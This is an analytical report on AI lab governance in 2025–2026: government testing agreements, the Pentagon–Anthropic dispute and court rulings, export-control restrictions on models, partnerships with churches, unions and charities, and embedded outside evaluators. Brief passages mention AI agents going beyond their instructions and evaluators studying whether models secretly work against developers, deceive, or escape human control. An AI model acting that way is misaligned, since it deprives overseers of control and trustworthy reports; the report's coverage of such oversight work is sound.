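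This is the clearest evidence so far that contact with an outside institution made a lab's product safer. Selection can't explain the improvement, because the testers found particular flaws that the company then removed. The account comes from OpenAI, but NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credits the research with concrete security improvements at both companies. The improvement came from the testers' work, not from the prestige of having an agreement. It also required very little of OpenAI, since fixing a bug in a day is much easier than holding back a profitable model for months.

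Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, has tested models since November 2023. From May 2025 it had deeper access to OpenAI's safeguards, including unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users for attempts to make biological weapons. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and tested the system again after OpenAI strengthened it. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. The institute also publishes trends across labs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Such figures show the public how fast the danger is growing without exposing any one lab, but they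 are less useful for judging which labs are careful.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic did not allow its use for mass surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons. The department wanted "all lawful uses" and said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

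Each side had a reasonable argument. Elected governments, not suppliers, normally decide how an army fights, and a commander can't easily rely on a tool whose supplier sets conditions on its use. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea if the model isn't reliable enough for it, and the lab may be best placed to judge whether it is.

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually go elsewhere. The government went much further, with three measures that Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* (2026) lists:

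- On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, as quoted in Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to shut Anthropic out of the defence industry, meaning the companies that supply the military.
- In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

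OpenAI benefited almost immediately. It signed a contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). By early May, seven companies, not including Anthropic, had deals for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to an Al Jazeera report cited by Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

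### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California temporarily blocked all three measures. She wrote that the government usually reserves the designation for foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists, and that if it was worried about the military chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)). Reason magazine pointed out that the department had kept using Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was dangerous.

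In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The department gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, and it skipped safeguards that Congress requires, including a duty to consider milder measures first. Lin thought the real motive was probably retaliation against Anthropic for making a contract dispute public. But she put the ruling on hold for a week so that the government could appeal, and the Pentagon's technology chief said that the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026).

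In late August the California court went beyond its temporary order. The judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). This was a separate case, since that court does not hear appeals from California. A divided panel accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The majority broadly interpreted a law on the security of federal purchasing. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*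 (2026), from a technology trade association, called the decision troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic told the California court that the government's ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Anthropic made this forecast while trying to prove that it was being harmed, though Judge Lin agreed that the harm was real and would be hard to repair.

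The dispute could cost Anthropic revenue well beyond the Pentagon's own contracts. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Even without an official order, a contractor that builds software with Claude may find it simpler to switch to a rival than to prove that none of the work is connected to a military contract. Still, the company's valuation that June suggests investors did not expect the dispute to ruin it.

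Anthropic kept the favour of some officials and governments. The US government helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its release in June, three months after the Pentagon had declared the company a risk. California promoted its partnership with Anthropic, France invited the company's chief executive to Évian, and Trump hosted him for lunch four days after the September ruling.

Many outside groups filed arguments in the California case about harm to the public interest, including the danger that people would stop speaking openly about AI safety. These filings show that Anthropic had support among organisations that follow the subject, but not that ordinary customers liked it more, or that any who did made up for the government business it lost.

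### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The process that led to it began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a system with these steps:

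1. The government develops classified tests of how well models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
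4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer, though people often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

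The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model just because it could evade human control or help someone make a biological virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from safety, such as making AI respect human values, to security against attacks. It also warns of gaps if important developers stay out, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. Companies that take part may work more closely with security agencies, but may also face more probing questions about their models and training data.

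Choosing trusted partners is a new kind of selective engagement. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model early can fix its own security weaknesses before attackers get the same tool, while its competitors wait. It may also learn to build products with the model before those competitors do. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that agencies should help, but it doesn't guarantee them a place among the partners.

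### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that made it withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Commerce used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, instead of the new voluntary system. It told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either model, even if they were in the United States. Anthropic cut off all users, then made the models available again when the department lifted the restriction on 1 July.

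The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied it to nearly all foreigners and did not specify a military use. It is also unclear whether using a model exports anything. Fable 5's users receive answers but not the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

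Commerce's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs do this. But the department has previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A user of the models sued on 23 June, making some of these arguments, but the restriction ended eight days later.

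Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Because of the Pentagon dispute, many people suspected the government of acting on a grudge. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article and is very critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. The secrecy makes it hard to tell, because the government could have sent the same letter for a good reason or out of a grudge.

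### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after Commerce's letter, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. After OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do, the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

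OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). People had been asking since 12 June whether the government was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry. According to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the episode settled that question, but it did so only in part. Both labs had to wait, though OpenAI received a request before its launch and could still serve some customers, while Anthropic received an order after its launch and lost all access for 19 days.

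### Is this a licensing system?

The administration's position is that it does not license AI models. Under Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that a mandatory system would also need a legal basis, which the order does not cite.

Conner argues that the administration has built one anyway. It decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and it has shown what can happen to a company that falls out with it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, also describes the order as creating a system that is involuntary in practice.

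I think the critics are mostly right about June. Commerce's letter imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, though under the export control rules rather than Trump's order. OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after that letter, and OpenAI then waited for approval. But two cases within a month don't prove that every lab now needs permission. The order's disclaimer could also help a company in court if the government tried to block a model just because its developer had stayed out of the framework.

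The framework could settle some of this, but the public hasn't seen it. Officials met developers on 4 August, and the administration reportedly finished the text at about that time. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the text and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute depends on getting American models early. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

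Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence who takes part. The five labs with CAISI agreements are the obvious candidates, but those agreements are separate from the framework and predate the order. OpenAI behaved like a participant in June, before the framework existed. A small developer can't easily find out whether its next model would be covered, while a lab that was present in August presumably knows more. This could plausibly entrench established labs, even if the government didn't intend it.

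Some companies seem to want clearer rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump, now missed the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

### What other labs could learn

Labs learned from the ChatGPT Agent tests that they benefit from letting government testers look for flaws. OpenAI got free expert help and public credit, and the flaw the testers found was fixed before it became public.

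The Pentagon dispute had little to do with dangerous capabilities. It showed labs that they can lose far more than a contract by limiting military use of their models, particularly if they argue about those limits in public. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, contractors may be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A lab that thinks its model is too unreliable for some weapon might then keep quiet, or stop restricting that use.

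The case of Mythos and Fable is more worrying because it could easily lead another lab to describe its next model less frankly. Anthropic announced that a model was unusually good at hacking, and within about two months the government had restricted it. Officials had reason to act if the model was really dangerous, and their own tests might have shown the danger without the announcement.

The GPT-5.6 case suggests that officials treat a lab more gently if it talks to them before a launch, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had also let the government test Fable 5 before releasing it. OpenAI's better relations with the administration may have helped, and so may the timing, since it is easier to delay a launch than to undo one. Together, these events give labs an incentive to be open with officials in private and make it riskier to be open in public. The CAISI agreements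 don't correct this because they don't require anyone to publish the test results, as the Congressional Research Service notes of the first two.

In the two-lab example, recognition worth 20, given only to Careful labs, was enough to keep both labs Careful. Suppose that a Careful lab, because it looks for dangers and reports them, also has a 50% chance of a government restriction that lowers its payoff by 20. A Fast lab doesn't look, so it has nothing to report and avoids the restriction. The average reward for care then falls to 10, below the 11 needed, and each lab does better by going Fast. The government could prevent this by testing every lab's models itself, so that a lab gains nothing by not looking, and by publishing how long a restriction can last, so that a lab knows how much it could lose by reporting a danger.

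## Partnerships with churches, unions, charities and evaluators

In May 2026, while Anthropic was suing the US government, the Vatican invited the company to speak beside the pope. Labs gain by appearing with churches, unions and charities because many people trust these groups more than they trust AI companies, though the groups can't order a lab to withdraw a model. Nonprofit evaluators can also make a lab more credible, and several now have staff working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

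### The Vatican and Anthropic

On 25 May Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which is about protecting people in an age of AI. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative teaching documents a pope can issue. According to the National Catholic Reporter, no pope had presented one in person before. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies what happens inside AI models, spoke at the same event to an audience of mostly Vatican officials, diplomats and academics.

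The invitation grew out of older contacts. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) report in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’* that the Vatican had been talking to Silicon Valley companies for a decade and included Anthropic as part of that effort. Anthropic had also taken advice from Catholics. It names three Catholic thinkers, including the Vatican bishop Paul Tighe, among the contributors to Claude's constitution, the document that guides how the model behaves. A senior Vatican source told the National Catholic Reporter that the Church did not usually invite an outsider and wanted to take a fuller part in discussions about AI. That explains why the Vatican invited a technology company, but not why it chose Anthropic over Microsoft or IBM, which had worked with the Vatican on AI ethics since before Anthropic existed.

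The encyclical criticizes companies like Anthropic. Leo objects to the concentration of power and data in a few private hands and calls for strong laws and independent oversight. He writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ...", which could apply to a company that writes a constitution for its own model. He also asks developers to slow down. The pope and Anthropic were close on lethal uses of AI. Leo rejects leaving irreversible, lethal decisions to AI, and Anthropic was in court partly because it would not allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons.

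In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) accepted much of the criticism and said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the pressure to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said good intentions don't remove these influences, so labs need outside critics "who will tell the labs when we are failing". The speech was unusually frank for a company founder, but he promised nothing in it, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic will act on criticism.

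Winfield and colleagues report that some critics saw the invitation as a papal stamp of approval for Anthropic. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with religious groups in the US for the Future of Life Institute, disagreed. He compared Olah's appearance to a papal audience with a head of state, which recognises someone's importance without endorsing what they do. But he also praised Anthropic for showing "genuine goodwill and integrity". Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest involved in the Vatican's talks with the industry, defended the invitation on practical grounds. He said that people in the industry had asked for help with a technology that worried them, and that the Church could only influence it by acting now.

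The encyclical is the best evidence against the charge. The pope used an event with Anthropic's co-founder to demand outside regulation of companies like his, which he could hardly have done if the company controlled the text. Vatican officials declined to say who contributed to it. The critics still have a point, because far more people will probably see a photograph of Leo shaking Olah's hand than read the document. The Church also got no right to check Anthropic's conduct. The Church's most direct influence on a product is probably through the constitution, but readers can't tell which parts, if any, Bishop Tighe's advice changed.

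### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Vatican asked more of companies in an earlier project. In February 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed along with the Italian government and the UN's food agency. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, joined in 2024. Signatories accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Nobody audits the signatories, and the principles are too general for an outsider to tell when a company has broken one.

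The Rome Call is more specific about facial recognition, which it names as a technology that especially needs regulation. Within four months of signing it, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Both companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The protests explain their decisions better than the Rome Call does, because Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week.

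### The teachers' academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, based in New York, with $23 million from three partner companies. The union planned to give free training to 400,000 teachers over five years, about a tenth of those in the country.

| Company | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
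| Microsoft | $12.5 million over five years | 54% |
| OpenAI | $10 million over five years, including $2 million in technical help and other support in kind | 43% |
| Anthropic | $500,000 for the first year | 2% |

If the academy reaches its target, the companies will have paid less than $58 per teacher. That is cheap for an introduction to people who influence what schools buy and what students use, especially when it comes from their own union. A smaller developer would find it hard to match. But the academy is weak evidence of entrenchment, because Google was not a founding funder and a great many American classrooms already use its software.

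The AFT runs the academy, and its president, Randi Weingarten, said that teachers had to have a say in how AI entered schools. The union kept its right to criticise AI companies, and in January 2026 it left Musk's social network X over sexualised images of children that users had made with Grok. But Musk's companies were not paying for the academy, so this doesn't show how the union would treat Microsoft or OpenAI after a similar scandal. A better test would be whether the academy teaches the faults of its funders' products as thoroughly as their uses.

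The companies promised the union training and support, but they did not agree to change their products or to let teachers inspect how the companies had tested them for use by children. The partnership may make teachers better at using AI, which would be worthwhile, but the public learns almost nothing from it about whether the three labs are careful.

### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media, an American charity that rates films, apps and other media for families, has dealt with OpenAI as a partner, a critic and an opponent in a political campaign. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to write guidelines and teaching materials on AI and to select family-friendly versions of ChatGPT, without announcing a sum of money.

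The charity kept criticising OpenAI, its partner. In November 2025, it and Stanford researchers published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and concluded that none was safe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The testers could use the products like any other customer, so they didn't need OpenAI's permission to look for problems or publish them. Consumer groups have this advantage over evaluators that study unreleased models.

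In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT and named the charity Common Sense Media among the groups it had consulted. But it had announced the controls days after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. The lawsuit probably influenced the timing more than the partnership did, though the charity may have improved the design.

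Common Sense Media backed a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The charity then proposed a ballot measure, which would let voters pass the rules directly, and its partner OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two measures, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

The joint text required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. It also banned advertising aimed at children and chatbots that encourage children to depend on them emotionally. OpenAI had therefore accepted binding rules with outside audits in principle, which goes further than anything it promised in Seoul or New Delhi. Other children's advocates complained that the compromise was weaker than the charity's own proposal, particularly on families' ability to sue.

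It is hard to say who gained more. Two competing measures might both have failed, and OpenAI could have far outspent Common Sense Media, so the compromise may have been the strongest law the charity could get. But OpenAI got to help write rules for the whole industry alongside a group that parents trust. Other chatbot companies would have to follow those rules without having helped negotiate them. The charity also had a new reason to be gentle with OpenAI, because it now needed the company's money for their shared campaign.

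### Evaluators inside the labs

Teachers and parents can judge a chatbot by using it, but they can't see how a lab trains its models or how its unreleased models behave. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so even if others did not. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea.

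Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun with METR, a testing nonprofit that also tracks safety frameworks. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

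OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work by four outside groups, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping monitor and debug training.

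The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for METR at Anthropic come mainly from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report for a Ukrainian news site, and those for Transluce from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
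|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| What the lab can remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
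| Other limits on publishing | Can't reveal what Anthropic removed | Can't use staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

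Anthropic's terms are better for the public on nearly every line. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on releasing results about internal models is a serious gap because outsiders know least about those models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by an AI blogger, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of what Altman pledged in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because the main readers of its work are OpenAI's researchers.

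But OpenAI's terms have improved. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report. Apollo Research can now explain the conditions it works under and where they limit its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic's pledge, to the White House accord, which asks for outside auditors, or to a run of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. If the pledge played a part, this is an example of labs competing to look open.

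### What the access has revealed

METR's first results from this deeper access to Anthropic, published on 5 November, show both the value and the limits of inside access. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

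The public statement wasn't false, since Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it would have given readers the wrong idea of how close the company was to a doubling, and only someone who had seen both versions could point that out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also said that the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

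The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public from this assessment, which covered much more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

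AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about this problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement. Other researchers can challenge that judgement only if they see the evidence. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to reach one. Until AI evaluators have similar standards, a published table of test results may be more useful than a confident conclusion.

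### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. OpenAI also has to approve the individual Transluce staff who come. It says it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable.

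Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for its pilot either, except to cover costs such as computing.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client's fees, but it also sells services that help businesses use Claude, and a damaging report could hurt those sales. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic admits it would be better if a government or a shared industry fund paid.

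Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the lab for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR is too small, has no power that Anthropic can't take away, and has staff with close social ties to the labs, which METR itself discloses. METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November suggests that this verdict is too harsh, at least on whether METR will say unwelcome things. But the essay is right about METR's power, since Anthropic can carry on even if METR reports that a threshold may have been crossed.

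METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need to stay on good terms with the companies shaped the exercise. The companies also had a "silent exit option", which let them drop out without the public hearing of it, so readers can't learn anything from the list of those that stayed.

Labs have a lot to gain from a good report. In the week of the METR announcement, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and featured its safety measures prominently in its presentation to investors. Like the audit in the two-lab example, letting an evaluator in should hurt a careless lab more than a careful one. The more evidence a lab can remove, the smaller that difference becomes.

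### Walking out

A partner that is free to leave and explain why can inform the public even when it has failed to change anything. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice, and it later brought in charities, universities and campaign groups, including Access Now, which defends human rights online. Access Now resigned in October 2020 with a public letter.

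Access Now wrote in its letter that it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought groups like itself had a shrinking role. It wanted a ban on uses of facial recognition that allow mass surveillance, and had concluded it could pursue this better from outside the partnership. The letter was only one member's view, and many other nonprofits stayed. But it gave the public an insider's account of how much influence civil society had, which a list of members doesn't show.

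Access Now lost fairly little by leaving, because its campaigns did not depend on the partnership. The AFT would have to find another $23 million or close its academy, and METR would lose the internal evidence that its assessments rely on. Both could still leave, but a lab can expect them to tolerate more before they do. A contract could partly offset this by requiring the lab to announce when it cuts an evaluator's access or ends a partnership early, and by letting the evaluator publish its own account of the reasons.

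## Comparing the cases: safety, market position and pace

The requirements for labs varied widely across the seven cases. In one, a lab had to open its models to government testers, and in another, its chief executive had to attend a lunch. In the table, a lab counts as "in" if it signed or, where there was nothing to sign, if it took part at least once.

| Case | What a lab needed to get in | Who checked | What a breach cost | Which labs were in |
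|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight promises, after an invitation for the first companies | Nobody official | Bad publicity | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | An invitation, then in Seoul a promise to publish a safety framework | Nobody official | Bad publicity | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral; Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China |
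| Paris and New Delhi summits | In New Delhi, a promise of usage statistics and tests in more languages | Nobody official | Nothing so far | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| EU code of practice | A signed form | The EU's AI Office | A possible fine under the AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral; xAI for one chapter |
| Advisory boards and leaders' lunches | An invitation | Nobody | Nothing | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral |
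| US testing agreements | Access to new models for government testers | The testers | No announced penalty | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| Churches, unions, charities and evaluators | Money, a speaker or inside access | Evaluators, on limited questions | A partner that might leave or publish | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |

Google and Meta are in the last row mainly because they joined METR's pilot study of AI agents, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each had several partners.

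A public body checked the labs in only two of the seven cases, the EU code and the US testing agreements. These are also the only two without Meta, which refused to sign the code. It is unclear whether Meta turned down a testing agreement or was never offered one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in all seven cases, whatever the host asked for.

### Do safety grades predict who gets in?

The Future of Life Institute grades the leading AI developers on safety twice a year. For its summer 2026 edition, it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

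The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, which the institute gathers from public documents and a survey sent to each company. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then grade each company from A to F in each area, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the grades to numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages them.

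eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with only 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Near the bottom, xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, and Mistral came last. The next table compares each company's rank with the number of cases it was in.

| Company | Place in the index | Cases, out of seven | Frontier Model Forum member |
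|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 7 | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) | 5 or 6 | 1 | No |
| Alibaba | 5 or 6 | 0 | No |
| xAI | 7 | 4 | No |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0 | No |
| Mistral | 9 | 3 | No |

At first sight, the grades predict inclusion well. The three labs included in every case also ranked in the top three, which would happen by chance once in 84 times. The rank correlation between grades and inclusion is about 0.8, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

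The correlation comes entirely from the companies at the top of the table, though. Among the bottom five, it is slightly negative. Hosts included xAI and Mistral, which both got an F, a combined seven times, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which did better, a combined one time.

Market position explains the top four places just as well as the grades do, because those four companies are also the only Forum members in the index. It explains the lower places better than the grades do, if we also consider nationality. Mistral is the best-known European developer, and xAI is one of the largest American ones. Size alone isn't enough, since Alibaba is a much bigger business than Mistral but was in none of the seven. Hosts mostly seem to have wanted a leading company from a friendly country.

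The timing supports the same conclusion. In the previous edition, from December 2025, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026 Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, but Elon Musk still had lunch at the White House in September. The December edition did not cover Mistral, so the French hosts at Évian had no grade to go by when they invited it in June, though they could easily have found out that it had not published its safety framework.

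Nine companies are too few to show whether grades or funding explain inclusion. The top three are among both the best funded and the best graded, and no statistical method can separate the effects of two things that always occur together. The index also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, which are often invited. The link between grades and inclusion would weaken if any of these companies received a very low grade and strengthen if any received a high one.

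The grades are partly circular, too, like the scores for the White House commitments. OpenAI leads in risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", and some of that testing came through agreements with governments. Companies that answer the survey also give the reviewers more information, and only five of the eight answered it for the December edition. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

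### Did recognition improve the grades?

The chosen labs do score better on safety, but the index contains little evidence that being chosen made them safer. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the labs that hosts include most often, had all "weakened or voided" pledges to stop on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels. Recognition did not prevent this, and no host dropped them for it. They might have retreated further without recognition, but the lower-scoring labs had made too few such pledges to serve as a comparison group.

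The ratings of the two Chinese labs in the middle of the table suggest that law may do more. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba has published a safety framework, and the reviewers think the two labs' ratings largely reflect Chinese rules rather than the labs' own leadership. If so, domestic regulation lifted two labs that hosts rarely invite above two that are often invited. This is only the reviewers' opinion, but they had no obvious reason to favor Chinese regulators.

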